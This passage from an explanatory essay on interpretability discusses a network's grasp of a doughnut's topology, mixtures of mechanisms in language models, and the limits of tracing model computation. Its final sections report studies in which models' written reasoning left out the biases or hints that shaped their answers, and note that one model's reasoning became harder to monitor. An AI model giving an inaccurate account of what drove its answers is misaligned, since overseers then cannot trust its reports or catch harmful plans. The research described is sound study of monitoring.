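V − E + F = 2 − 2g,

where F now stands for the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so it has no holes. A ring built from nine four-sided faces has nine corners and 18 edges, which gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0 and therefore one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network acquires a structural understanding of the doughnut's single hole from examples that each describe only one point.

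This understanding is fractured in the sense he describes. Two radii, 2 and 0.7, define the whole shape, but the network represents it with 4,481 weights that produce a patchwork of flat pieces. Changing one number in the formula is enough to describe a thinner doughnut, whereas the network takes only a position as input and would need further training to represent one.

Freeborn's example also leaves unclear whether the program that extracts the surface is part of the system. His main discussion treats it as part of the system, but a footnote calls it the human investigator's tool. This matters because he says that a probe trained afterwards provides evidence about a system but does not add to what the system can do. If the footnote is right, the network has learned a surface with a hole in it, but only the investigator can derive the number of holes.

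Freeborn's fragments do not compete, because each covers its own region, as each flat piece of the doughnut does, whereas the mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe in language models can process the same sentence at the same time and favour different answers. In explaining what makes machines strange, Freeborn emphasises awkward variables. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the Othello network represents the board in terms a player could recognise, and they find language models strange mainly because these models combine many mechanisms of very uneven quality.

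### Whether a mixture can understand

A sceptic can accept these findings and still deny that a mixture of mechanisms counts as understanding. If understanding belongs to the whole system, one sound mechanism among many shortcuts may not be enough. Beckmann and Queloz concede part of this. People also use shortcuts, but they can notice and override them, and they look for a few principles that explain many cases. Language models show only scattered signs of such control.

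The objection is weak when the mechanisms work together. Different numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so the correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine a sum. Neither of Claude's paths can add by itself, but together they can correctly add new numbers whenever the estimate is that close. The objection is much stronger for the argument about apples, because there the shortcuts prevented the model from using a method it had. Whether a mixture counts as understanding therefore depends on how its parts interact on a given task, which researchers have to examine case by case.

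### What the explanations leave out

Researchers can seldom trace the internal process of a large model. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the computation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work.

Researchers also tend to find concepts they already have. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, and the Jacobian lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. A concept with no single-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, such as who bit whom. Researchers can't make sense of some of its lists, and can't tell whether these are noise or something they have failed to recognise.

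Reading a model's written reasoning can miss what influenced its answer, though it looks easier than examining the internal process. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

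A model's written steps can help produce its answer even if they leave out what decided it. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, suppressing the readable states harmed the model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps. The researchers think this is because the text stored results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal states.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Reading a model's internal states could partly compensate for this, but the researchers who developed the Jacobian lens do not claim it would reveal every harmful plan. If training has reinforced a behaviour often enough, the model might carry it out automatically, as it did the Spanish continuation, without depending on anything the lens can read.
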